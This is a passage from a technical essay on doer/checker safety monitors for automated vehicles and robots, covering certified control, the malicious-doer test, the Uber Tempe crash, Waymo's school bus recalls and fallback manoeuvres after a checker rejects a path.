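A warning state is one from which the robot could reach the catastrophic state in a single step. An extended arm in the margin is a warning state because the platform might speed up, and a folded arm at high speed is one because the arm might unfold. A folded arm in the margin is also a warning state, because the platform could speed up and the arm could unfold in the same step.

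The monitor has two interventions, braking and preventing the arm from extending. It can use neither, either or both in each of the three warning states, which gives 4³ = 64 possible sets of rules. A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of states a model allows, searches these for sets that make the catastrophic state unreachable but still let the robot reach the other states, so that it can do its work. Braking in all three warning states would be safe, but the robot could never drive fast, even with its arm folded. The rules in the table avoid this, but they prevent the robot from staying in the margin with its arm extended, which Machin and colleagues consider an acceptable loss.

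The model checker verifies only the rules it was given. The code on the 2016 slides swaps the two interventions, so the monitor brakes when the arm is folded and locks the arm when it is already extended, even though the slides define the lock as working only on a folded arm. The swap is presumably a mistake made in preparing the slides, but the same mistake in the monitor's software would let the platform speed up with its arm extended. Developers therefore have to verify the code that runs on the machine as well as the model.

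The width of the margin depends on the machine's physics. Machin and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not exceed 3 m/s, with a monitor that applies the emergency brake above 2 m/s. If the robot could accelerate at 2 m/s², the monitor and brakes would have half a second to take effect. The method assumes that they act in time, under stated limits on things like floor slope and motor torque. It also assumes that the monitor's sensors are perfect, which redundancy and conventional verification must make approximately true.

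These assumptions are easier to accept for a robot arm than for a car. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* lists applications to a manufacturing robot, an airport maintenance robot and a robot that feeds livestock. The 2014 method compares each observed variable with a fixed threshold, but the minimum gap between two cars changes with their speeds. A car's checker could get around this by calculating the minimum gap with RSS and using the actual gap minus that minimum as the variable. The rules would still depend on accurate measurements and wouldn't cover hazards that the analysts never listed.

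### Evidence supplied by the doer

The arm's monitor needs only a speed and an arm position, but a car's checker needs to know where the road users are. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) argues that the conventional design therefore doesn't work for cars. A checker should be verifiable, meaning small enough for a formal proof or exhaustive testing; tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when it has to; and sensitive, meaning it prevents collisions across a wide range of typical conditions. The paper concludes that a checker that interprets the sensor data itself can have any two of these properties but not all three.

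A checker that uses LiDAR can mistake snow for an obstacle. A LiDAR scanner measures distances by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and snowflakes reflect them too. A simple checker might brake when more than 10% of the reflections come from close by, but it would then miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. A lower threshold would catch the motorcycle but also stop the car for snow. The checker needs a filter to tell the two apart, which makes the checker harder to verify.

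In certified control, the doer submits a certificate with each proposed action. The certificate contains sensor readings that the doer has selected to support the action and, where necessary, an interpretation of them. The checker tests whether the readings show that the action is safe. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, and certified control takes advantage of this. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the doer can't alter or invent any.

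This offers a way around the difficulty with perception and ASIL D. If a neural network makes a mistake while preparing a certificate, the certificate should fail the test, so in principle the network could stay at QM. The sensors, the checker, the low-level controls and the brakes would still need ASIL D.

#### The LiDAR experiment

Jackson and colleagues first built a certificate for driving straight ahead in snow. Each reflection shows that the line from the scanner to the reflecting point is clear. The doer removes the points that look like snowflakes (those with unusually few neighbours) and submits the rest in horizontal rows. The checker then tests three things:

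- Distance: every point lies at or beyond the car's stopping distance.
- Spread: the points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead.
- Density: the spaces between neighbouring points are no larger than a set limit.

If a certificate passes, no obstacle both wider and taller than the spaces between the beams can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one beam. The doer can't hide such an obstacle by leaving out its points, since this would leave a hole in the pattern.

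The team tested the design on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. When the way was clear apart from the confetti, the checker accepted certificates. The team then altered the doer so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The density test failed, and the checker prevented the car from continuing.

The checker took 32 lines of code and the doer's side took 2,162, all but 98 of which belong to two general-purpose libraries. A checker that filtered snow itself would probably depend on similar libraries, and someone would have to verify them. The team proved by hand that the 32 lines meet their specification, and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to about 100 points.

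The prototype treated the car as always moving at top speed, because the model car couldn't measure its speed accurately enough. Its LiDAR readings were also unsigned, although separate timing tests suggest that signing can be fast enough. A simple scheme based on a shared secret signed and verified 100 points in 1.4 milliseconds, while one common public-key method took about half a second.

#### The lane-detection experiment

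Lane markings are harder to certify, since a camera image doesn't show distance directly. Here the certificate contains the image, the proposed left and right lane lines as curves, and the data needed to convert between the camera's view and a view from above. The checker tests whether the lines are parallel and the right distance apart (12 feet on a US freeway). It then uses conventional image processing to find bright edges in the image and tests whether they coincide with the proposed lines.

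Jackson and colleagues ran this checker on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that finds lanes with a neural network. The checker caught several wrong lane detections, all of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected some scenes because queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded. The method can therefore work on real data, but these individual cases do not give an error rate.

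Each check took about 0.18 s on a laptop, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 m. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this is too slow for production, though within an order of magnitude of the speed needed. A simpler version, with coloured tape on the floor and no neural network, had 1,072 lines of code in the doer and 325 in the checker. This ratio of about three to one is far below the ratio for LiDAR.

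In a further test, the checker caught doers that cheated by proposing false lines, altering the image, sending old images or sending nothing. It accepted only images less than 0.8 s old, and ordered a stop if it received no certificate for 0.8 s. That is a long time on the road. As the response time in the RSS example, 0.8 s would raise the minimum gap to about 55 m, before adding any time for the brakes to respond.

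#### Limits of a certificate

The LiDAR certificate contains only shapes and distances. A paper bag and a rock of the same size leave the same hole in it, so the checker stops the car for both. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points of a valid certificate. Low obstacles are harder to detect at a distance because the scanner's rows spread apart. At 20 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 50 m. Rows spaced 2° apart are separated by about 1.75 m at that range, so the scanner could miss a person lying in the road. Scanners with closer rows reduce the problem.

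The certificate also describes the road at only one moment. It can show that no large obstacle is within the stopping distance, but not that a cyclist at a junction will stay out of the car's way. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS criteria to certificates for crossing traffic. The checker would then need evidence of other vehicles' speeds, and probably assumptions about their behaviour.

Some evidence is hard to put into a certificate. In one well-known kind of failure, a car mistakes a band of sunlight on a concrete barrier for a lane line. The team reproduced this with a strip of tape on a raised platform, and a certificate combining camera and LiDAR data correctly failed because the strip was not on the ground. But the certificate contained no evidence for the doer's calculation of where the ground was, so the designers still had to trust the ground-finding software.

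Certified control may be hardest to apply to end-to-end driving, because it assumes that designers can justify the doer's actions with a logical argument, and an end-to-end network provides no such argument. This may not matter for simple properties, though. A separate program could select the LiDAR points that show a proposed path is clear, regardless of how the network produced it. If the program failed to find good evidence for a safe path, the car would stop needlessly.

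### Certificates since 2025

*Planning to Stop* (2026) separates proposing from checking for one task, bringing an irregularly shaped robot to a stop at its goal. Its guarantee covers a finite sequence of motions over a stated horizon, and applies to the real robot only if the calculated bounds on the robot's motion are valid and the controller does what the certificate assumes. The design includes a braking manoeuvre as a safe way to abort. Some other acceptance tests similarly require a plan to have a verified escape path.

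Other researchers use "certificate" to mean a mathematical function that separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. If the function meets certain conditions everywhere, the system can never cross into the unsafe states. Developers can train a neural network to act as this function, but proving the conditions for every possible state in advance takes a lot of computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) instead uses a monitor that checks the conditions during operation, and only for the region the system could reach next. In a simulated satellite rendezvous, the monitor detected violations with little extra computation.

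That check still relies on a model of how the system moves. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses the case where the model has become wrong, for example because of disturbances the designers did not foresee. Its monitor compares the system's observed motion with what the certificate implies and raises an alarm once the evidence against the certificate is strong enough. The statistical method limits the chance of a false alarm within an episode, however long the monitor runs. But the evidence takes time to build up, so a car's checker might approve several unsafe paths before the alarm.

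## Can the checker's definition of unsafe be complete?

A checker can reject only the outputs that its definition of unsafe covers. If the definition leaves out a kind of unsafe output, the car relies on the doer alone to avoid it. The doer is then safety-relevant after all and needs its own integrity rating, however well the checker tests for everything else.

The rating comes from the usual hazard analysis. Suppose a checker tests for collisions but has no rule about school buses. In Texas, for example, drivers must not pass a school bus while it displays its stop signals. Engineers might rate an unlawful pass S3 because it could kill a child, C3 because nobody in the car can intervene, and E3 because the car meets stopped school buses fairly often but not on every trip. These ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C. No checker covers the requirement, so the planner must meet it at the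 full ASIL C. If the planner consists of separate modules, its developers may be able to confine the requirement to one of them. An end-to-end network has no separate modules, so one missing rule in the checker raises the rating of the whole network.

### The malicious-doer test

*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) proposes a thought experiment that exposes such gaps. Developers assume that the doer knows every aspect of the design and tries to cause harm in the worst way possible, then ask whether it could succeed. The doer here means every part of the system that the developers have not classed as safety-related, including sensors, actuators and software. If it could succeed, it is safety-relevant, and the developers must build it to a sufficiently high integrity level. They may still argue that the harmful behaviour is unlikely in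 practice, but they need strong evidence for this.

The test makes sense without assuming that a planner has intentions, because a QM planner comes with no rigorous evidence about which errors it makes, so an assessor has no good reason to rule any of them out. Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that performance limitations appear only in particular driving situations, so a planner's errors do not occur at random moments. For example, a planner that handles partly hidden cyclists badly will fail when one is present, which is when failure does the most damage.

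The checker in the car park makes a good subject for the test. It assumes that road users keep a constant velocity, looks for collisions within 2.0 s and brakes at 4.05 m/s². Suppose its builders took it out onto city streets without changing these numbers. A malicious planner could then do at least the following:

- Cross a junction on red whenever the checker predicts no collision in the next two seconds.
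- Drive at 10 m/s past a child who is standing at the kerb. The checker predicts that the child will stay there. If the child steps out 8 m ahead and the checker brakes at once, the car still hits the child at about 5.9 m/s (21 km/h).
- Drive into a flooded lane, since water is not a road user.
- Head for a stationary car at 20 m/s. The checker rejects the path 40 m before the impact, but the car needs 49 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 8.7 m/s.

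The stationary car is a kind of hazard the checker already covers, but the checker can catch it too late. A car at speed v covers 2v metres in two seconds and needs v²/(2 × 4.05) metres to stop, so the rejection comes too late at any speed above 16.2 m/s (58 km/h). The builders could fix this by making the checker look further ahead. The flooded lane needs a new rule. It is a realistic hazard, as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows. The report, which the robotaxi operator Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, concerns cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

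Traffic rules also protect people whom a driver has not seen or whose movements the driver has misjudged, so a red light matters even when the junction looks empty. If the junction really is empty, crossing on red hurts nobody, and the checker was arguably right to let the car through. But if a cyclist is approaching behind a van, stopping at red protects the cyclist even if the driver doesn't know the cyclist is there. A checker that tests only for predicted collisions has to detect the cyclist first, and the minimum gap in RSS doesn't help if the sensors have missed the cyclist.

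### Partial coverage, overrides and health checks

In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (2019), Koopman, Kane and Black name three ways designers can trust the doer without noticing. The conference paper covers good and bad safety arguments, including faults they had seen in numerous safety cases.

A collision-only checker is flawed because it covers only part of what is unsafe. The design implicitly relies on the doer being free of certain classes of defect, which may include defects in the requirements. For example, if nobody thought of flooded lanes, the planner's developers probably left them out too.

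A command override lets the doer overrule the checker. Designers are tempted to allow this because a simple checker tends to reject some safe behaviour. For instance, it might require a wide margin around obstacles to simplify its calculations. If that margin is half a metre on each side, the checker will stop a car 2 m wide from entering an alley 2.6 m wide, even though the car would fit with 30 cm to spare on each side. An override would let the car through, but it would also let a faulty doer carry out unsafe commands that the checker would otherwise block.

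The designers have two sound alternatives. They can accept the detour, or they can give the checker a more exact model of the car and the alley, which means more software they must build to high integrity. Koopman, Kane and Black regard this trade-off between permissiveness and simplicity as inherent. With the certificates of Jackson and colleagues, the doer also argues for its own proposal, but it cannot override the checker, which tests the evidence and keeps the final decision.

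A health check tests whether the doer is working, not whether its output is safe. In a typical faulty design, the doer tests itself and sends the safety layer a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The safety layer takes over if the self-test reports a fault or the heartbeat stops. Developers may have built this layer to a suitable functional safety standard, and it looks like a checker on a diagram. But the design assumes that the doer is fail-silent without doing anything to ensure it.

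The heartbeat may come from a timer interrupt, in which a hardware clock regularly pauses the running program to execute a short routine. That routine can keep sending the heartbeat after large parts of the driving software have crashed or started to produce wrong results, so the safety layer receives its signal on time and lets a dangerous path through. The self-test runs inside the planner and may fail along with it. Even a perfect health check would show only that the doer is operating as designed, and a learned planner that is operating as designed can still pull out in front of a cyclist.

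### Internal and external constraints

Health checks are still useful if the checker also monitors the road. Törngren and colleagues, at KTH in Stockholm, combine the two kinds of monitoring in a design with a nominal channel and a safety supervisor. The nominal channel is the doer, and the supervisor contains the checker and a simpler driving function. Safety constraints determine when the supervisor takes over.

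Internal constraints concern the state of the doer and the vehicle. The supervisor reads error flags and diagnostic reports, and takes over at once if the doer reports a critical internal error. It also tests whether the doer's behaviour is plausible, for example by comparing the planned path with the one the car follows.

External constraints concern the driving situation. Following too closely or moving into a lane where another car is approaching would violate one. The general form is a limit on estimated risk:

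R̂(m, Δt) < R_max

Here m is the situation as the sensors have observed it, Δt is the time reasonably needed to react, R̂ is the estimated risk over that time, and R_max is the highest acceptable estimated risk.

The internal and external constraints each cover gaps in the other. The doer is too complex for the supervisor to detect every error inside it, but an undetected error may still lead the car into a situation that violates an external constraint. During normal driving, the supervisor treats such a violation as a sign that the doer has failed, and takes over. If another driver causes the danger, the doer should respond with its own safety manoeuvre, and the supervisor steps in only if the doer doesn't do so or violates an internal constraint during the manoeuvre. The external constraints also have gaps, because nobody can list every hazardous situation in advance. Törngren and colleagues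 therefore want the car to estimate risk continuously, hoping that a general estimate will catch situations missing from the list.

The malicious-doer test shows how much of this depends on where the supervisor gets its information. A malicious doer would report that it was healthy, so any constraint based on its own reports fails the test. In the KTH design, the doer also sends the supervisor a list of nearby objects and their expected intentions. If the supervisor relied on that list, the doer could keep the estimated risk low by leaving out a pedestrian. The design therefore gives the supervisor additional, independent sensors, which protect it against a false list unless they also miss the pedestrian.

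Törngren and colleagues set out in a table which channel must detect each source of danger while the car is driving. In a simplified form:

| Source of danger | Doer detects it | Supervisor detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users and the surroundings | Yes | No |
| Faults in the vehicle platform, such as the brakes | Yes | No |
| Random or systematic faults in the doer | Yes | Yes |
| Random or systematic faults in the supervisor | Yes | Yes |
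| Common cause faults | No | No |
| Performance limitations of the doer | Undecided | Undecided |
| Performance limitations of the supervisor | Undecided | Undecided |

The entries for performance limitations are undecided because the obvious remedy, a supervisor with simpler and more defensive perception, could create a new hazard. Such a supervisor might detect a pedestrian whom the doer has missed, but it might also detect obstacles that aren't there and brake hard for them. Törngren and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that the supervisor cannot overcome all of the doer's performance limitations, or at least that doing so is not trivial.

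That gap might be tolerable for a conventional planner, but performance limitations are probably the main source of dangerous output from a learned planner, so the table leaves open how to treat the errors that developers want a checker to catch. The table also makes the doer solely responsible for detecting danger from other road users, although elsewhere in the paper the supervisor steps in when the doer fails to respond. A doer with that responsibility could hardly be rated QM.

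### The crash in Tempe

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crossing.

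The automated driving system first detected her 5.6 s before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h). It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it did not detect that she was walking towards the car's lane. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road outside a crossing.

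The system recognised an imminent collision 1.2 s before the impact, when preventing it would already have taken harder braking than the design permitted. The system then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the permitted braking still could not prevent the collision, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make an impact less severe. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 s before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB found that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risk among the contributing factors.

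The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a safety layer that monitored only for faults in the doer would have had no fault to respond to. An external constraint might have caught the danger. Volvo had fitted something close to one at the factory, a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could both detect pedestrians and cyclists. Unlike a checker, these systems did not inspect the planned path, but they could respond to an imminent collision independently of Uber's software.

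Uber's design automatically switched off both functions whenever its own system was driving. Volvo and Uber explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The brake module also had no rule for which system took priority if both sent braking commands. A doer/checker pair needs a rule that gives the checker's command priority.

Volvo later simulated how its functions would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and direction. The emergency braking activated 1.4 s before the impact. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the result may somewhat overstate the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation,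 recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy by switching off Volvo's functions without fully replacing them. The operator was then the only independent check on the doer, so whenever she looked away, the pedestrian's safety depended on the doer alone. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's functions active during automated driving. It also gradually removed the one-second suppression and changed the system to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

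### School buses

A test for imminent collisions would probably have helped in Tempe, but it might allow the manoeuvre that Waymo's December 2025 recall concerns. Waymo gave its account to the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Afterwards, a car that was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November.

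Waymo also said that the sensors used to detect vulnerable road users and avoid collisions were fully functional as the cars drove past the buses. The case shows that a car can be fully equipped to avoid collisions and still do something the law forbids because it endangers children. A checker that assumes children standing on the pavement will stay there would predict no collision. Waymo did not describe a separate checker, so the case does not show that one failed.

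The regulator treated this as a matter of traffic law. NHTSA described the problem as traffic safety violations in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, and asked about the system's ability to obey school bus laws in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

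The checker could have a rule against passing a school bus that is showing its stop signals, but it would then have to recognise the bus and its signals, which is a harder perception problem than measuring the distance to an obstacle. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, after the software update. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended, though nobody was hurt.

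If a checker let such an answer cancel a rejection, the remote assistant could override the checker, and the safety case would have to cover the assistant as well. If the checker relied on its own perception instead, the developers would have to build its software for recognising school buses to a high integrity level.

A rule in the checker would have a clear advantage over a correction to the planner because it would apply whatever caused the pass, whether a bad prediction, a wrong priority or a mistaken answer. Waymo's update removed one cause, but most of the incidents NHTSA found in its investigation happened after the update was complete. In November 2026 the agency therefore opened a further inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate (NHTSA, 2026). According to The Straits Times, Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.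 NHTSA has not yet determined the causes of the later incidents.

### What a narrower domain and a partial checker can justify

The checker's definition of unsafe needs to cover only the operational design domain. Törngren and colleagues expect that in a well-controlled domain many traffic hazards will disappear or become unlikely, which makes the constraints easier to write. For example, a truck that shuttles between two warehouses on a private, fenced road will meet no school buses or red lights, so a fairly short list of rules might cover everything dangerous it could do.

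Restricting the domain to a small map is not enough, though, unless the restriction also removes the hazards. Uber's system in Tempe could operate only on routes the company had mapped in advance. The crash happened on an 11.2-mile loop that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times. Operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for this. The software's designers had not allowed for this hazard, even though it was well known and within the domain.

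Some component also has to keep the vehicle inside its domain. Uber's software prevented operators from engaging the system off a mapped route, but relied on them to observe the weather limits. If the checker has no rule for deep water because the truck never drives in floods, then whatever stops the truck from driving in floods is part of the safety argument. Tighter restrictions also make the vehicle less useful. Törngren and colleagues mention separate lanes for automated vehicles as one way to limit the hazards, but they see practical limits to this, and few cities could give a robotaxi service its own lanes.

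It is also true that a checker can do a lot of good without being complete. Volvo's emergency braking covered only part of what can go wrong on a road, and it would probably have saved the pedestrian's life. Suppose that a planner without a checker would cause ten serious accidents per million hours, nine by hitting road users in plain view and one by ignoring signals. A perfect collision checker prevents the nine and cuts the risk by a factor of ten. Any sensible developer would install it. (Measuring the share that a real checker prevents is a separate problem.)

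A QM rating for the planner requires more than that. The remaining accident rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the rate of 10⁻⁹ in Koopman and Wagner's example, and it depends entirely on the planner. If a software release doubled the rate at which the planner ignored signals, the car's accident rate would double too, and the checker would not detect the change. Only evidence about the planner can bound this rate, and ordinary quality management does not provide strong enough evidence.

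Under ISO 26262, developers can split the requirement not to collide with visible road users between the planner and the checker, but not the requirement to obey traffic signals, because a collision checker does nothing to meet it. The planner must meet that requirement at its full ASIL, so it is not a QM component, however good the collision checker is.

Waymo defends its cars by arguing that they rarely go wrong. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer said that the cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week and perform better around them than human drivers, who had once improperly passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year in the Austin district. He may well be right, but the comparison needs violations per encounter for both groups, and some reason to believe that the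 next release will not change the figure for the cars. Koopman, Kane and Black ask for this kind of strong evidence when a doer could cause harm but its developers consider that unlikely, and a developer who has to provide it is already treating the doer as safety-relevant.

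## What must happen after the checker says no?

When a checker rejects a path, the car is still moving and needs another path to follow. The simplest doer/checker pair is fail-silent and shuts the doer off. That is fine for the electric motor in the ASIL example, which can safely stop at any moment, but a car on a motorway must keep steering.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the fallback brakes at 4 m/s². Stopping takes

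30 / 4 = 7.5 s and 30² / (2 × 4) = 112.5 m.

During those 7.5 seconds, if the doer has failed, another component must find the lane, steer along it, control the brakes and watch for obstacles.

### How quickly the fallback must take over

The change of control may have to happen very quickly. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, used a BMW 2.17 m wide and lanes 3.5 m wide, which leaves about 0.67 m on each side. If such a car enters a bend with a radius of 500 m at 30 m/s and the steering commands stop, so that the wheels straighten, it crosses the lane marking after about 26 m, or 0.86 s.

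ISO 26262 calls this period the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The interval depends on both the fault and the situation. The same fault would leave the car several seconds on a straight, empty road and less than 0.86 s on a tighter bend.

The fallback has to act before the interval ends, because a car drifting outwards keeps drifting briefly after the wheels turn. Following the bend takes a sideways acceleration of 1.8 m/s². If the fallback adds another 1.8 m/s² to bring the car back, it must start within about 0.61 s to keep the car inside the lane. Pek and Althoff allow 0.3 s for either the steering or the brakes to respond to a command. That leaves about 0.3 s to detect the fault and switch to the fallback.

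A checker that runs ten times a second and waits for two bad results in a row, to avoid reacting to a glitch, can use up 0.2 s or more of this time. The delay also depends on when in the cycle the fault occurs, since a fault just after one check goes undetected until the next. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, built a laboratory demonstrator from existing automotive control units, injected faults into it and measured the switchover time, including best and worst cases. He judged the result acceptable for realistic uses. Designers should use the worst case, because a fault near a bend can occur at any point in the cycle.

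The 7.5 s stop can last longer than the fault-tolerant time interval, because once the fallback has control, the car is in what ISO 26262 calls emergency operation, which keeps it safe until it reaches the safe state. The fallback must therefore take control within a fraction of a second and then keep working for many seconds. If detection, switching and response take 0.6 s, the car travels another 18 m before it starts to slow down, and the whole stop takes about 8.1 s and 130 m.

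A rejected path is less urgent than a doer that has stopped working. If the checker inspects each path before the car follows it, the controllers can stay on the previous path briefly while the fallback takes over, provided that path was safe to continue. The fail-safe trajectories described below are based on this condition.

### Possible responses

A fallback can do several things with a moving car, and the more useful ones need more equipment to be working.

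| Response | What must still work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Brakes, steering, lane detection and a view of the road ahead | The car stops in traffic |
| Follow a stored path to a stop | Brakes, steering and a measurement of the car's own motion | The road may change after the path was calculated |
| Pull over, then stop | The same as braking in the lane, plus a view of the shoulder and any lane in between | It takes longer and needs a free space |
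| Continue with reduced functions | Most of what ordinary driving needs, at a lower speed | The car stays exposed to traffic with damaged equipment |

A stored path needs the least perception, because the car could in principle follow it with every camera switched off. But a path that stops the car from 30 m/s must last at least 7.5 s. A pedestrian walking at 2 m/s covers 15 m in that time, enough to cross four lanes. The path is safe to follow blindly only if it was calculated to allow for such movements.

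Lodder, van der Ploeg and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving*, simulate a line of automated vehicles, one of which suffers a severe fault, such as a power steering failure, and has to park on the road shoulder. They compare braking at once, while the vehicle is still in its lane, with steering onto the shoulder first and braking there. A decision module picks the second option if the shoulder is long enough.

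Braking in the lane stops the car sooner than moving out of the lane first, but it keeps the car in traffic for longer. Lodder and colleagues limit sideways acceleration to 2 m/s². At that limit, moving 3.5 m to the side takes at least 2.6 s, with the car accelerating sideways for half the distance and slowing for the other half. At 30 m/s the car covers 79 m in that time. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs about 190 m and 10 s in all to stop, but it is out of the lane after the first 2.6 s. Braking in the lane would take 112.5 m and 7.5 s, but the vehicle behind would have to brake as well.

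The controller used by Lodder and colleagues also needs the size of the steering fault in its model of the car, so that it can command a larger steering angle to compensate. They assume that a separate diagnosis has already found and measured the fault. They also assume a straight road, and leave avoiding other traffic during the manoeuvre to later work. A fallback on a real motorway would need both the diagnosis and a way to avoid other traffic.

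Continuing with reduced functions is attractive for minor faults. Slowing down greatly shortens the braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. At 15 m/s the car in the example needs 28 m to stop instead of 112.5 m. But a slow car on a fast road is itself a hazard, and the checker has to use different limits.

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, describe how this might work for a parcel delivery van. Their onboard monitor calculates a zone around the van from its speed and steering angle, and uses LiDAR to test whether the zone is free of obstacles. It also tests whether the camera image is sharp enough. If either test fails, the van makes an emergency stop. A safety driver in a remote control centre can then release the brake and choose how the van continues, for example under remote control or in a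 limited autonomous mode, in which the van drives more slowly and the monitor uses a smaller zone.

The smaller zone lets the van pass an obstacle that would otherwise block it indefinitely. It also weakens the check, so Aniculaesei and colleagues give the remote driver part of the responsibility for driving in this mode. The safety argument must therefore cover the remote driver, the video picture and the radio link. The van still has to handle the first half-second after a failure without them.

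### Failover missions

Koopman and Wagner argued that when the doer fails, a car only has to complete a failover mission, a short trip that ends in a safe state, so it doesn't need a second complete driving system. The fallback can leave out most of what makes driving hard, such as navigating across a city or merging smoothly. If its mission excludes lane changes, it also doesn't need the sensors that watch the adjacent lanes.

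A short mission also reduces exposure to random hardware faults. Suppose that the fallback's computer fails at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The chance that it fails during a mission of 10 s is

10⁻⁶ × 10 / 3,600 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁹.

A fallback that had to drive for an hour would be 360 times more likely to fail. Even that might be tolerable, since the fallback drives only after the doer has failed. Schorn makes the related point that cars need to tolerate only single faults, while aircraft have to tolerate more, because a car can usually reach a safe state sooner and more easily.

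The calculation assumes that the fallback was working when its mission began. If it has been idle and untested for 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed is about 10⁻³, and the risk of it failing during the ten seconds is negligible by comparison.

Törngren and colleagues keep the fallback running at all times. Their supervisor has two loops, which share the supervisor's own sensors. One monitors the doer and determines whether to take control from it. The other continuously analyses the traffic and plans a safe manoeuvre, even while the doer is driving well. When the first loop switches control, the second already has an up-to-date analysis of the traffic and a manoeuvre to carry out.

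Keeping the supervisor running saves time as well as exposing failures. A computer that had to start up, find the lane and begin tracking the surrounding vehicles would hardly have time to do so in the 0.3 s available on the bend. The drawback is that the supervisor's sensors and computer must run on every trip. The sensors must be highly reliable, but only for the short duration of a safety manoeuvre, and Törngren and colleagues see them as developments of those in today's emergency braking systems.

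If a tyre goes flat, Törngren and colleagues leave the safety manoeuvre to the doer, which may still be working perfectly and probably has the better sensors. But both channels send commands to the same steering and brakes, so the whole design requires these to be redundant. Otherwise, a steering or brake failure could leave the car unable to carry out either channel's plan.

### Paths that always have a way out

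A working fallback can still take over too late. If the doer has driven up close behind a lorry at 30 m/s, redundancy cannot create a safe manoeuvre. The checker must therefore reject a path early enough for the vehicle to escape, so it has to identify an escape manoeuvre before it accepts the path.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, built a checker on this principle. It aims at legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff set out a version of the method in detail. In each planning cycle, the checker works through these steps:

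1. It receives the doer's intended path, which the doer has planned around the most likely behaviour of everyone else.
2. It predicts every legal movement of the surrounding road users, as regions of road that they might occupy at each moment.
3. It finds the last point on the intended path from which the car can still avoid all these regions.
4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory, an emergency path that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
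5. If it finds one, it joins the first part of the intended path to the fail-safe trajectory and releases the result. If it does not, the car continues on the path released in the previous cycle, including its emergency ending.

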